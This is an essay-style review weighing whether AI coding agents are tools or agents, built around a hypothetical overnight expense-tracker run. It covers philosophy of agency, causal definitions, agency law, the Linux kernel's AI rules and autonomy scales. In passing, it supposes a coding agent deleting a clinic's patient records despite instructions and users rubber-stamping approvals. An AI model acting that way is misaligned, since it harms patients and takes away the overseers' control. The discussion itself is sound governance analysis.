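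Suppose somebody stops the expense-tracker run after the error message in step 5 and asks what will happen next. The physical stance is no practical help. The design stance helps a little. Anyone who has read the nine lines of the harness knows that it will run the next permitted tool call and send back the result, but not what the call will be, because that depends on billions of learned numbers inside the model, which nobody can work through by hand. From the intentional stance, it is easy to predict that the system will put the day first, because it is trying to make the import work and has just found that 13 can't be a month. The same reasoning suggests that if the bank had sent scanned statements, the system would look for a program that reads scans, which would take very different commands from changing a date format.

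Wooldridge and Jennings conclude that an agent is a system whose simplest consistent description requires the intentional stance. A light switch does not meet this definition. One could describe it as a very cooperative agent that passes current whenever it believes somebody wants it to, but a simpler description is available. *The Intentional Stance, LLMs Edition*, a forum post, makes the same point about a hammer. One can say that a hammer wants to drive nails, but this adds no information because the hammer's design already explains what it does.

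It is less clear whether a system has beliefs just because the intentional stance predicts its behavior. In 1971 Dennett called the choice of stance pragmatic. A chess player could refuse to treat the computer as an intentional system and accept its checkmates, and calling the computer's information "beliefs" made no difference to the predictions. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) went further and held that any system whose behavior is "reliably and voluminously predictable" in this way is a believer in the fullest sense. The case that coding agents differ in kind from tools needs something like the later claim. On the earlier one, describing a coding agent as having aims may only be a useful way to predict its next command.

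Recent papers disagree about whether AI systems are agents. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) defines beliefs as representations of how things are and desires as representations of how they should be. It argues that if describing a system in these terms is useful, that is at least good evidence that the system is an agent. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) argues that language agents can have beliefs and desires on a wide range of philosophical theories, though perhaps not on one that defines these states by the roles psychologists find for them in human minds. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) finds no strong evidence that AI systems have the agency people ascribe to them. It argues that even if a model's words have meaning because they correspond to things in the world, this doesn't show that the model intends anything by them.

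The evidence from coding agents is mixed. *Can AI systems have free will?* concedes that inconsistent answers to different prompts would count against real beliefs and desires. An onlooker who credited Ivanov and colleagues' purchasing agent with the aim of buying only from American vendors would have predicted the wrong behavior, because the agent judged vendors by their names. One can defend the stance by crediting the agent with another aim, such as finishing with a script that runs. But an onlooker who picks the aim after seeing the result can explain any result, so in a fair test, the onlooker has to name the aim before the run.

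### When actions have different effects

In *Discovering Agents* (2022), Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, most of whom worked at the AI company DeepMind, tried to make this idea testable by experiment. They defined an agent as a system that would adapt its policy, or rule for choosing actions, if its actions influenced the world differently. A rock that happens to fit a pipe blocks the water perfectly, but it isn't an agent, because it would lie there just the same if the pipe were wider.

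Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability 0.9 and in the left-hand one otherwise. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it meant to go with probability 0.75 and slips the opposite way otherwise. If it heads right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

and if it heads left, the chance is 0.30. Now make the ice so bad that the mouse goes where it meant to with a probability of only 0.25. Heading right gives

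0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.30

and heading left gives 0.70. A mouse that has had the chance to learn about the new ice will head left in order to slide right. It has changed its rule because its moves now do something else, and for Kenton and colleagues this makes it an agent.

A further check distinguishes the mouse's goal from its means. The mouse would stop adjusting to the ice if its position no longer affected whether it got the cheese, so its position was only a means. In principle, the same check could show whether a coding agent is trying to produce correct totals or only to pass a test. Researchers would break the link between the two and see which one the agent pursued.

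To compare programs in this way, suppose somebody secretly alters the date library on the translator's computer so that "%d" reads the month and "%m" reads the day. A library is ready-made code that other programs call.

A compiler given a program that contains "%d/%m/%Y" produces the same machine instructions as before. The finished program now misreads or rejects the dates, but this doesn't affect the compiler's next translation.

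A 2021-style code completer works from the text around the cursor. That text hasn't changed, so the completer still suggests "%d/%m/%Y", which no longer works.

The coding agent first writes "%m/%d/%Y", as it did in the original run. The altered library takes the first number as the day, so the test passes and the model keeps the line. In the original run it ended with "%d/%m/%Y". The model and the request are the same in both runs, and the final programs differ only because different code works in each.

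The completer fails the test for agency less clearly than the compiler does. If a comment in the file explained the swap, a good completer might well suggest the other format. Kenton and colleagues count people as agents because people usually adapt once they are suitably informed of a change, and it would be odd not to let the completer be informed too. But the completer needs someone to describe the change in writing, whereas the coding agent can discover it by running the code.

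Adaptation during a run also differs from adaptation in training. Kenton and colleagues hold that the training process of a reinforcement-learning system is an agent, because a different environment would have produced a different policy. The finished policy generally isn't one, because it stays fixed. A coding agent's model weights also stay fixed during a run. Strictly, the model follows one unchanging rule for choosing the next tool call from the history so far, and it followed that rule with both libraries. On a looser reading, the policy is the way the system handles dates in this project, which changed between steps 3 and 7 because of the result of the first attempt.

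The case for agents needs the looser reading. If the training counted as well, code completers would also be agents. Had the altered library always been the standard one, programmers would have written their code to suit it, and a completer trained on that code would have picked up the opposite habit. Even a compiler would qualify, because its developers would have adapted it to a different processor. Kenton and colleagues accept that the choice of variables in the causal model can affect whether their method identifies an agent, so they leave room for either reading.

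*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) criticizes the method on related grounds. It depends on separating ordinary variables, such as the mouse's position, from those that set how the ordinary ones depend on each other, such as the slipperiness of the ice. Kenton and colleagues don't define what puts a variable in the second group. One can write essentially the same causal model with or without such variables, and the method finds an agent in one version and none in the other. The paper also calls the method theoretical, not something to apply in practice. (The swapped date library is a thought experiment here, though a programmer could try it in an afternoon.)

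Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, build on the causal definition. They work at IBM Research, so their employer has a commercial interest in the subject. A system has what they call functional agency if it meets three conditions:

- it generates actions towards an objective, based on information from its environment;
- it can represent how actions relate to outcomes;
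- it adapts when that relation changes, in a way that maintains or improves its performance.

The expense-tracker run meets the first condition with its tool calls and the third with the corrected format. Whether it meets the second is less clear. Miehling and colleagues credit a language model on its own only with "association", meaning correlations between prompts and responses. They rank this below a self-driving car's model of how steering changes its position. A coding agent can make an edit and see the result, which may make up for some of the shortfall, and the diagnosis in step 6 at least looks like reasoning about a cause.

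Miehling and colleagues describe functional agency as autonomy in means and not in ends, which is nearly the same as the premise that the user states the end and the system chooses how to reach it. But they also treat functional agency as a spectrum, so their work gives more support to the claim that coding agents are agents than to the claim that coding agents differ in kind from everything before them.

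### Thermostats and chess programs

Definitions of an agent broad enough to include coding agents may also include things that everyone calls tools. Franklin and Graesser accept that a thermostat meets every condition of their definition, remarking that "strange things sometimes happen at the extremes". Dennett applies the intentional stance to a thermostat too, saying that it turns off the boiler when it comes to believe that the room is warm enough.

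The causal definitions handle the thermostat better. If the heater began to cool the room, the thermostat would keep it running as the room got colder. Kenton and colleagues therefore don't count a thermostat as an agent unless one includes its designers, who would have built it differently if they had known the heater would cool the room. Miehling and colleagues don't count it as an agent either, because it can't adapt.

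A chess program is harder to exclude. Its user gives it the goal of winning, and it chooses the means. It works out the consequences of possible moves, and an opponent predicts it best by asking what it is trying to do. This was already true of the chess computers of 1971, but Dennett called their rationality "pinched and artificial" because they were machines for playing chess, which no man or animal is. If chess programs are tools, choosing the means and being predictable from an aim aren't enough to make something an agent, and if they are agents, the shift from tool to agent happened more than half a century ago.

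The best reply is that an agent pursues a goal by many different means. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* proposes a "unity condition." An animal seeks food in many different ways, in response to many different things it senses, and no chemical description would pick out just those behaviors. They belong together because the animal wants food and does what it thinks will provide it. One simple mechanism explains everything a thermostat does, so saying that it wants something adds nothing to the explanation.

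A coding agent looks more like the animal in this respect. It could have fixed the dates by changing the format, installing a library that guesses formats, cutting each line at the slashes or leaving the translator a question. These commands have little in common except that each is a way to get the dates right. They do all come from a model that predicts text, as a sceptic may point out, but the same model would also produce a sonnet on request. Text prediction therefore doesn't distinguish the date-fixing commands from the model's other output, just as an animal's chemistry doesn't distinguish its search for food from its other behaviour.

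A chess program falls somewhere between the two. Its games vary enormously, but its only goal is to win, and it pursues that goal with a single procedure, searching through legal moves and scoring the resulting positions. A coding agent takes on any goal that someone can type, whether an expense tracker or a compiler, and with a shell it can write programs that its developers never supplied. This breadth probably also separates it from the softbots, if one thinks of those as programs with a narrower repertoire.

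This reply establishes a large difference but not a sharp line. An engineer could give a thermostat control of the windows, then the blinds, then the power to order fuel, and the single-mechanism description would work a little less well with each addition. Protevi (2016), in notes for a university course on *True Believers*, reports that Dennett himself sees no "magic moment" between thermostats and people, only a large difference of degree. Someone who insists on a difference of kind can say that people usually mean just a big enough difference of degree by the phrase. That is a fair answer, but the size of the difference then depends on what the systems can do.

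The range of goals a coding agent can pursue won't persuade someone who thinks a tool is a thing with no purposes except its user's. To that person, a system that will pursue any goal a user types looks like the most general-purpose tool anyone has built.

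## The view that coding agents are still tools

People who think coding agents are still tools can accept nearly everything the other side relies on in the expense-tracker run, but they argue that the purpose was the translator's. The system would have done nothing that night if she hadn't typed her three sentences, and only she would have lost anything if she had deleted the tracker the next morning.

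Some people who hold this view care less about what the system is than about the word "agent", which they think draws attention away from the people who built the system and the people who used it, even though lawyers and software projects still look for one of those people when something goes wrong. Someone could find this argument persuasive without having an opinion on whether machines have purposes.

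### Intentions and reasons

The standard theory of action in philosophy goes back to Elizabeth Anscombe's book *Intention* (1957) and Donald Davidson's paper *Actions, Reasons, and Causes* (1963). On this theory, a being acts only when something it does is intentional. Davidson's example is a man who flips a switch to light a room and unknowingly alerts a prowler outside. Alerting the prowler was also his action, because it was the same event as flipping the switch, which he did on purpose. If he had stumbled against the switch in his sleep, he would not have acted.

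Davidson thought that an intentional action is caused by a reason with two parts: an attitude in favor of some outcome, such as wanting light, and a belief that the action will help bring it about. A guest who has a good reason to leave a party, but leaves only because the fire alarm goes off, has not left for that reason. Anscombe thought that an action is intentional if it makes sense to ask "Why?", meaning what the agent's reason for it was.

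In step 7 of the run, the model put the day before the month so that the import would accept a payment from 13 April. The import had to accept it so that the test would pass and April's spending would come out right. April's spending matters only to the translator, who wants to know where her money goes. On the tool view, the intention behind the whole run is therefore hers, just as the intention behind a typed letter is the writer's and not the typewriter's.

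In another of Anscombe's examples, a man goes shopping with a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the list says butter and the man buys margarine, the mistake is in what he did, but if the detective then writes "butter", the mistake is in the record. The translator's request works like the shopping list, so if the tracker files her April groceries under March, the mistake is in the tracker and not in the request. But the list is hers, so someone who says the system has intentions has to explain what would count as the system failing by its own list, even when she is perfectly satisfied.

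The standard theory supports the tool view less than it first appears to, because an action can be intentional wherever the attitude behind it came from. A man who wants a particular brand of butter because of an advertisement still buys it intentionally. If the model has something that works as a favorable attitude towards passing the test, it doesn't matter on Davidson's account that a company trained the attitude into it or that the translator's message triggered it. Defenders of the tool view must therefore argue that the model has no such attitudes at all, which returns them to the dispute over whether the beliefs attributed under Dennett's intentional stance are real or only useful descriptions.

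An experiment could test whether the model's diagnosis in step 6 caused the change of format in step 7. A researcher could delete or alter the diagnosis, run step 7 a hundred times and count how often the model still made the same edit. If the edit never varied, the diagnosis would look like a rationalization rather than the cause of the edit. Such a test could at most show that something in the system functions as a belief. It would leave open whether anything functions as a desire.

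In *Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Wissuchek and Zschech (2025) avoid the problem by choosing a definition of agency that doesn't require mental states of this kind. They regard the idea that artificial agents might develop such states as speculative. Their definition is sensible for sorting products, which is their aim, but it won't persuade someone who thinks those mental states are essential to agency.

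### Norms of its own

Another account of agency does not require intentions, so even a bacterium can be an agent. *Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009) sets three conditions. An agent has to be an individual that distinguishes itself from its surroundings, initiate some of its interactions with them, and regulate those interactions by its own norms. For example, a bacterium that swims away from sugar will starve, so it is failing by a standard that nobody imposed on it.

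The expense-tracker run does poorly on individuality. The harness ran on the translator's computer, the history was stored in a file, and the model ran on a company's servers, where it was probably answering many other people at the same time. Engineers chose the boundary around "the agent" and could have drawn it elsewhere. The run does better on being a source of activity, because the model issued every command between the request and the summary, though it needed the translator's message to start and the harness to call it again at each turn.

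The system fails on norms because, although the run had a test as its standard of success, nothing would happen to the system if it failed that test. Even if the tracker had misfiled every payment, the model would have been unchanged.

When summarizing this account, Wissuchek and Zschech describe the third condition as behavior guided by specific goals or objectives. They then combine it with three conditions from an older account by Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders: interaction with an environment, independence from direct control, and the ability to learn. Their version allows people to set the system's goals, and they name GitHub Copilot as an example of an agentic system. If the third condition requires goals "of its own", no coding agent comes close to qualifying, but without those words even a code completer may qualify.

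Under the stricter version, programming better doesn't make an agent less of a tool. An agent that could write an operating system in an afternoon would have no more at stake than the translator's did. An agent that had to pay its server bills out of its earnings, and shut down when the money ran out, would come closer to the bacterium even if it programmed badly. Reports of longer and more independent runs therefore give someone who holds this view no reason to change their mind, and they may no longer be talking about what most people mean by the question.

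The usual reply is that employees also take their goals from others. A programmer at a bank doesn't choose what to build and may not care whether the bank's customers ever use it, but nobody calls her a tool. This defeats the simple version of the argument, that anything whose purpose comes from outside is a tool, but not the version about stakes, because the programmer ultimately works for reasons in her own life, such as paying her rent or keeping a promise to a colleague. She can also refuse the work, or do it and resent it.

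Defenders of the version about stakes usually let an agent's norms include habits and commitments as well as staying alive, because people regularly act against their own survival. They then have to explain why a disposition that training has fixed in a model, such as declining to write a virus, isn't the model's own norm. They can answer that the company put it there, but children also get many of their norms from their parents.

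### Five conditions and a commanded agent

*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Ferreira, 2026) offers a theory under which the tool view can be right about nearly all the facts and still be wrong. Ferreira, who works at Wyrde AI, is mainly interested in assistants that stay with a person all day. Such an assistant has to judge whether, when and how to act, which Ferreira calls the activation problem. Its options include asking, waiting and leaving things alone. The paper reports no experiments.

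For Ferreira, a system is an agent only if it has all five of these elements, at least in part:

- standing intent, a commitment that lasts and guides its choices;
- situated perception of the circumstances it is in;
- significance appraisal, a weighing of how much the situation matters;
- constrained selection, a choice among behaviors that stays within what somebody has permitted;
- feedback with revision, so that results change what it does later.

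The expense-tracker run has standing intent for as long as the task lasts, and it has perception. There was some constraint on the agent's choices, mostly from the harness and the model's training, as the translator let it run any command without asking her. The run also has feedback, since the model behaved differently after the error message. Ferreira gives a thermostat half marks for feedback because it senses the effect of its switching but never switches differently as a result.

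This leaves appraisal, for which Ferreira sets two tests. The system has to draw on something it retains besides the latest input, such as its picture of the task or the likely consequences of an action, and it has to weigh how important the matter is instead of applying a fixed rule. A chatbot without memory that refuses a harmful request fails the first test because it judges the request in isolation. An office program that forwards a message because the sender is on a list of important people and the calendar shows a meeting uses stored information, but it fails the second test because it only checks whether those conditions hold.

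Ferreira gives coding agents half credit for appraisal. Before a risky step, they usually check the state of the task and the probable result, then may go ahead, test first, do less or ask. This is just enough for a coding agent to count as a delegated agent, which acts on someone's behalf under an authorization that the person can withdraw.

No such check appears in the nine steps of the translator's run. The model never assessed whether the order of day and month mattered enough to leave her a question. If it had been about to overwrite april.csv and had stopped because the file might be her only copy, it would have met both tests. So the same product may show the missing element in one run and give no sign of it in another. In a separate comparison of general approaches, Ferreira gives language-model harnesses no marks for appraisal. A system with only what such a harness provides would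 be a "delegated system", the same class as a thermostat. That classification depends on one borderline score, and Ferreira recommends flagging such cases.

Ferreira counts the coding agent as an agent even though the translator commanded the run. In Ferreira's theory, a command comes from someone with authority over the system, tells it to act, and calls for action now, and the translator's request met all three conditions. Ferreira grants that a commanded agent may have no say in whether to act and that a coding agent has no goals of its own, but the definition of an agent does not depend on where a goal comes from. A defender of the tool view will reply that Ferreira has defined the disagreement away. This objection has some merit, but it also applies to a definition that requires an agent to have goals of its own.

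The theory is more useful for assessing the claim that coding agents start nothing unasked. DeepSeek's prototype, which can notice a bug report in a group chat and submit a fix, seems to be a counterexample. On Ferreira's theory, whether it is one depends on what happens between the report and the fix. If any bug report automatically starts the repair routine, the report triggers it as a falling temperature triggers a thermostat. If the system evaluates whether the report deserves attention and could ignore it, then it acts on its own initiative, even though somebody once told it to look after the project. In Ferreira's terms, a standing instruction authorizes an action but doesn't command it. Defenders of the tool view can still say that a person installed the system and pointed it at the chat, which is true but a much weaker claim than that the system waits for orders.

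### The people behind the word

Suppose the clinic starts using its poorly tested booking system, and two patients turn up for the same appointment. A natural headline, "AI agent double-books patients", would leave out the manager who put the system into use without trying it, whoever wrote a test for only one time slot, and the company that sold the coding agent as fit to work overnight.

Rehak (2025), in *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise*, argues that calling AI systems independent agents "only diverts from the actually responsible organizations" that program, buy and deploy them. For Rehak, agency implies an intention of one's own, an internal representation of the situation, the possibility of doing otherwise, a conscious decision and, in the end, responsibility, whereas AI systems get their intentions from outside. Rehak concedes that AI systems resemble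 large technical systems more than hammers, but points out that when they fail in use, the manufacturer or operator modifies them, as people do with tools.

Rehak treats the word "autonomous" in the same way. Engineers first used it for machines with some flexibility about means, unlike conveyor belts and assembly robots, whose movements were all fixed in advance. People still set the goals and rules. Rehak would therefore say "automated driving" instead of "autonomous driving", and by the same reasoning the translator used automated programming.

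One explanation for why the other word comes so easily is that people need little evidence before they see a mind. Rehak cites ELIZA, a program the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in 1966, as a warning about this. ELIZA played a psychotherapist by inserting people's own words into stock questions, and to Weizenbaum's dismay, people credited it with empathy. The warning also applies to the intentional stance. If an onlooker finds it natural to say that the coding agent "wants" to fix the dates, the reason may lie more in the onlooker than in the agent.

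Some of Rehak's reasoning is weaker. Rehak holds that AI systems behave deterministically, and that where their results vary, as ChatGPT's do, the variation comes from the developers' decision to build in randomness. But deciding to include randomness doesn't determine the output. Nobody at the company chose "%m/%d/%Y" for the translator's tracker. Rehak also says flatly that such systems have no internal representation of their situation, and explains language models as programs that keep adding a likely next word. That describes how the text is produced but doesn't settle what has to happen inside a model that reads an error message and finds the fault.

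Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), two computer scientists at Princeton, reach a similar conclusion in *AI as Normal Technology* without relying on a theory of intention. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, which changed a great deal but were still technologies. They present the view that AI is "normal" as a description of present AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future and a recommendation about how to treat it. They call AI a tool that people can and should keep under control, and they expect more and more human work to consist of controlling it. On this view, a coding agent could work unattended for a week and still be a tool, provided that people set its limits and can stop it. A critic could accept the description but doubt the prediction, and anyone who thinks that people are already losing control of AI will doubt that the recommendation can be followed.

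The obvious reply to Rehak is that one person can be responsible precisely because another acted for them. When a shop assistant gives a customer the wrong medicine, the shop's owner has to answer for the mistake because the assistant was working for the owner. Calling the assistant an agent helps explain the owner's responsibility and doesn't hide anyone who is responsible. Ferreira's theory includes this principle. While an authorization is in force, the person who gave it is responsible for what the agent does under it, and a separate party, the owner, keeps the power to shut the agent down. A customer may authorize the agent, and a software company may own it.

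So the word needn't hide who is responsible. Researchers could study whether it does in practice by showing readers, jurors and managers two accounts of the same accident, one calling the clinic's software a tool and the other calling it an agent, and asking whom they blame.

### What the law calls a program

The law already has a developed concept of an agent. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) explains it using the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a standard summary of American common law, the rules that judges have built up through their decisions. An agency relationship arises when two people agree that one, the agent, will act on behalf of the other, the principal, and under the principal's control. Lawyers have this relationship with their clients, as do directors with their companies.

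By this definition the translator's system was not an agent, because only a person can be one. A person here means a human being or a body, such as a company or a government, that can hold rights and owe duties. The *Restatement* (2006) also states the tool view clearly, saying that "computer programs are instrumentalities of the persons who use them". But it opens that sentence with "at present", and Kolt notes that it cites only one article in support and omits earlier scholars who disagreed. Legal writers are still divided. In 2006, one compared such programs to a typewriter, a calculator or a fax machine. Kolt thinks such descriptions are out of date and calls AI agents "not mere tools, but actors".

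Kolt uses the doctrine as a guide to what can go wrong when one party works for another, but does not claim that it applies directly to software. As a guide, the doctrine fits the overnight run well.

| Duty of a human agent | What it would ask of a programmer the translator hired | What happened in the run |
|---|---|---|
| Authority: stay within the instructions and interpret them reasonably | Work out what she wants, and ask when a doubt is serious | The model guessed the date order, corrected it after an error and asked nothing |
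| Disclosure: pass on facts she would want to know | Tell her how the tracker treats refunds, which she never mentioned | The model wrote a summary, but no duty governed what went into it |
| Loyalty: act for her benefit and not one's own or a third party's | Don't steer her to a paid service in return for a commission | The model had nothing to gain, though the company behind a model might |
| Delegation: appoint helpers only with her consent or in an emergency | Ask before passing the work to a subcontractor | The model did the work alone, but many harnesses let it start subagents without asking |

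The duty of loyalty exists mainly because human agents have interests of their own. Kolt finds only limited, though growing, evidence that AI agents pursue anything like self-interest. But a system without self-interest can still act against its user's interests, for instance by using her confidential data for another purpose, and the businesses that build these systems do have interests. Human agents also have a duty to disclose what they know or should know, but researchers still can't reliably establish what a model "knows" or whether it reports this accurately.

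Agency law stops being useful for AI agents when somebody has to enforce it. A principal can offer a human agent a share of the profits, and a court can order a disloyal one to pay damages. Kolt doubts that either would work on an AI agent, which has no salary to lose or reputation to protect and may work too fast for anyone to watch. This connects the legal argument to the one about stakes, because agency law assumes an agent who can gain or lose by what they do, and a coding agent can't.

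Calling the software an instrument also has a practical advantage. Kolt quotes the legal scholar Simon Chesterman, who points out that a principal isn't liable for what an agent does beyond its real or apparent authority. Suppose the clinic tells a coding agent to leave the patient records alone, and it deletes them. If the software were a legal agent, the clinic might argue that it had exceeded its authority. If that argument succeeded, the patients would be left with a claim against a program that owns nothing. The clinic can't make that argument if the software is an instrument. This is a serious problem for the reply that agents and responsible principals go together, because the principal isn't liable when the agent does something nobody authorized.

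A coding agent could act even if all of this is true. When a sheepdog kills a neighbor's lamb, the farmer is liable because the dog can't owe damages, but nobody concludes that the dog is a piece of equipment. Legal liability depends on who can hold duties and pay compensation, and something that can do neither may still do things that someone else has to pay for.

### Who signs for the code

Open-source projects have had to settle in their own rules whether coding agents are tools, because anyone may send them a change and may have used an agent to write it. According to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026), Linux developers agreed at their 2025 Maintainers Summit that human accountability for changes was non-negotiable, that purely machine-generated submissions were unwelcome, and that contributors should disclose the tools they used.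 The written rules came out with Linux 7.0.

The Linux kernel's *AI Coding Assistants* rules build on an older custom. Each change to the kernel, the core of the operating system, carries a "Signed-off-by" line in which a named contributor certifies that they have the right to submit the code under the project's license. Under the rules, an AI agent must not add this line, because only a human can legally certify this. The person who submits the change must review all the AI-generated code and take full responsibility for it.

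The version for Linux kernel 7.0 also included a request for an "Assisted-by" line naming the AI tool and model version. In November 2026, the text no longer included this request, though it referred readers to separate guidelines on generated content. "Assisted-by" recorded how somebody had made the change, which helped the project track the growing role of AI, while "Signed-off-by" records who takes responsibility for it.

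A supporter of the tool view can fairly cite these rules, which put the whole responsibility on a person. Yet the same document contains a procedure for an AI assistant that looks for bugs, and it reads like instructions to a junior colleague. The assistant has to read the full documentation rather than rely on keyword searches. It has to try to reproduce the bug and stop if the bug isn't real. If a fix doesn't work, the assistant has to drop it and try another, and at the end it has to state plainly what it couldn't build or test. According to the document, maintainers lose too much time to unverified reports. The assistant then leaves the result to the person who will report the bug and "must never send anything itself".

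The Linux kernel developers let the software decide whether a bug looks real but reserve the signature for a person, who may have written none of the code. Nobody writes a procedure like this for a compiler. One can reply that the document is just more input, which a contributor feeds to the model like any other text, and that a configuration file also tells a program what to do, though a configuration file doesn't leave that kind of judgment to the program.

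## The view that agency is a matter of degree, set by design

The Linux kernel's developers gave AI assistants a good deal of discretion but almost no power to act on it. Their rules let an assistant judge whether a bug looks real but forbid it to send the report. A third group thinks it is a mistake to ask whether such an assistant is a tool or an agent, because how much a program decides is separate from how much it may do without a person.

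People who hold this view usually claim that agency comes in degrees, along several dimensions, and that a system's designers choose the degrees. The first claim is easier to defend. Someone can accept it and still doubt that designers have as much choice as they think.

### Properties that can come apart

Casper and colleagues took the loose description of an agentic system used for their index from *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023). The four properties in that paper are underspecification (nobody has spelled out how to reach the goal), directness of impact (no person stands between an action and its effect), goal-directedness and long-term planning. A system can have more or less of each, so they are not a pass-or-fail test for agency.

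Their example is a review of the research on some subject. With a search engine, a person types the queries, opens the results, follows up the references and takes notes. A more agentic system needs only the subject and decides for itself which papers matter, which spares the user that choice but also takes away her ability to make it.

On this account, a system can work alone and still lack agency. Many factory robots run for long periods without an operator, but Chan and colleagues say these robots have no agency, because they stay inside the factory and affect only the product they are making.

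Chan and colleagues share Rehak's worry that talk of AI agency can hide the people responsible, but they draw the opposite conclusion and chose the word to counter the belief that developers fully control what their systems do. They argue that people who think software can't have agency won't notice when they hand over some of their own agency to it.

Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024), in *AI Agents That Matter*, also treat agency as a spectrum. They declined to add another definition and instead sorted the factors that existing ones rely on into three clusters. One concerns the environment and the goals: a system is more agentic if it copes with many kinds of task, long time horizons and unexpected changes. Another concerns the user, who gives instructions in ordinary language and supervises little. The last concerns construction, and here a system counts as more agentic if it makes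 plans, calls functions such as a web search, or lets the model determine the control flow. By that last measure SWE-agent was more agentic than Agentless, though both took in the same bug reports and produced the same kind of patch. (Narayanan and Kapoor, who call AI a tool in *AI as Normal Technology*, are both among the authors here. Evidently one can hold that a system is highly agentic and that it is a tool.)

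Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) propose a more elaborate scheme in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*. They compared seven definitions from computer science and extracted four dimensions, each with levels from 0 to 5. Autonomy is the capacity to act without outside direction, and its levels follow carmakers' scale for self-driving. Efficacy is how much the system can change its surroundings, weighted by how consequential those surroundings are. Goal complexity rises from a single direct aim to many subgoals that the system must balance and put in order. Generality is the range of tasks the system can handle.

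On these scales, a Waymo self-driving car gets 4 for autonomy and 2 for generality, while the 2022 version of ChatGPT gets 2 for autonomy and 3 for generality. There is no good answer to which of them is more of an agent. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, when it can operate a computer, both get 3 for autonomy. But AlphaGo gets only 1 for efficacy and 1 for generality, while Claude gets 3 for each.

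The efficacy scale fits coding agents badly. It distinguishes simulated environments from "mediated" ones, where a system affects the real world only through people, and physical ones, where it handles tangible objects. A coding agent that deleted the clinic's patient records would need no human intermediary and touch nothing tangible. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel put Claude mostly in the mediated group but note that it can also act more directly by sending requests to other programs. A scale designed for coding agents would probably need a separate category for environments that are real but digital.

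They also point out that the same underlying model can have a very different profile in a different environment or with different functions attached. This fact matters most to people who think designers set the degree of agency.

### Four ways to get code from a model

The four properties from Chan and colleagues are the easiest to apply to software. They have no units, so the gradings below are rough judgments.

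| Case | Underspecification | Directness of impact | Goal-directedness | Long-term planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line completion | Low: the programmer has decided what the line is for | None until the programmer accepts the suggestion | Low: it offers likely text | None beyond the next lines |
| Chatbot | Medium: it chooses how to write the piece described | None until somebody pastes the code and runs it | Medium: it aims at what was asked but can't check the result | Low: a person brings back each error |
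| Coding agent that asks before each command | High: three sentences may be enough | Low: every command waits for a person | High: it keeps trying until the test passes | High: each step depends on earlier results |
| Overnight expense-tracker run | High | High: every command took effect with nobody watching | High | High |

The last two rows differ in one cell. The translator could have turned one case into the other by changing the permission mode, with the same model, harness and request. Anyone who classifies by the model will miss this difference, while classifying by directness of impact will put a single product in two classes.

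The cells affect one another a little. If the agent had stopped to show the translator its first attempt at the import, she might have typed "the day comes first". The task would then have been less underspecified as well as better supervised, because she would have given an instruction about means.

The table also offers some support for the view that agents differ in kind from tools. Three of the four properties rise together between the chatbot and the cautious coding agent because the harness now sends the model the results of its own commands. A nine-line loop introduced that change all at once. The scheme doesn't rule out a shift from tools to agents, but it places the shift earlier than most people would, when the model began receiving the results of running its code, even with a person approving every step.

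### The user's role as a scale

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) make the strongest claim about design in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*. They distinguish agency, the capacity to form an intention (in a loose sense) and carry it out, from autonomy, the extent to which developers have designed an agent to work without its user. An agent that can only call a calculator, but does so all day in the background, has less agency and more autonomy than an agent that has many functions but keeps asking its user for advice.

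To show that autonomy doesn't depend on capability, Feng and colleagues imagine five versions of one agent, all with the same model and functions, and all asked to explain the economic effect of generative AI in the United States since ChatGPT came out. In the least autonomous version, the user plans the research while the agent suggests search terms and completes lines of code. In the most autonomous, the agent finds the literature, analyzes the data and writes the report, and the user can only read a log or switch everything off. This thought experiment covers only one request, but it is convincing within that limit because the model doesn't have to change between versions.

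Each level takes its name from what the user does. Applied to the expense tracker, the scale looks like this:

| Level | User's role | What the translator would do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Write the import herself, with suggestions when she wants them |
| 2 | Collaborator | Share out the work, perhaps keeping the import because she knows the bank's format, and take over any part she likes |
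| 3 | Consultant | Answer when the agent asks which way round the dates go, without editing the code directly |
| 4 | Approver | Supply a password or permit a risky step, and otherwise leave the agent alone |
| 5 | Observer | Read the log, with an off-switch as her only control |

The cautious coding agent in the earlier table is hard to place on this scale. It makes all the plans, as at level 3 or 4, but does nothing until somebody approves, as at level 1. The levels combine who plans with who authorizes, but a product's design can set these separately. The overnight run is also hard to place. Its user behaved like an observer, but she could have interrupted and typed a correction, which a level-5 agent doesn't allow. It was closer to a level-4 agent whose user had listed nothing that needed approval.

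A level also describes an agent's design, not how people use it. Feng and colleagues list "rubber stamping", where a user who has stopped paying attention approves whatever appears, among the open problems of level 4. With such a user, an agent designed for level 4 operates close to level 5.

Their proposal for measuring autonomy fits poorly with their main claim. In what they call an assisted evaluation, the agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If it falls short of a chosen success rate, a helper steps in, at first only to approve or reject and then with more and more advice, until the agent reaches that rate. The least help it needs to get there determines its autonomy level. But a stronger model needs less help, so a better model will usually be rated more autonomous even if nobody has redesigned anything. The test measures how much autonomy an agent could handle rather than how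 much its developers gave it, most of which one could read from the permission settings.

They also want independent bodies to issue "autonomy certificates", each stating the highest level at which an agent may operate with a given model, set of functions and environment. A change to any of these could invalidate the certificate. Qwen Code's token use rose by half between releases a day apart, so a coding agent might need recertifying every week, though Feng and colleagues suggest a faster procedure for minor updates.

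### Karnofsky's tool and Gwern's reply

On this view, designers choose how much agency a system has. People argued about what would influence that choice long before coding agents existed, mostly with much more powerful systems in mind.

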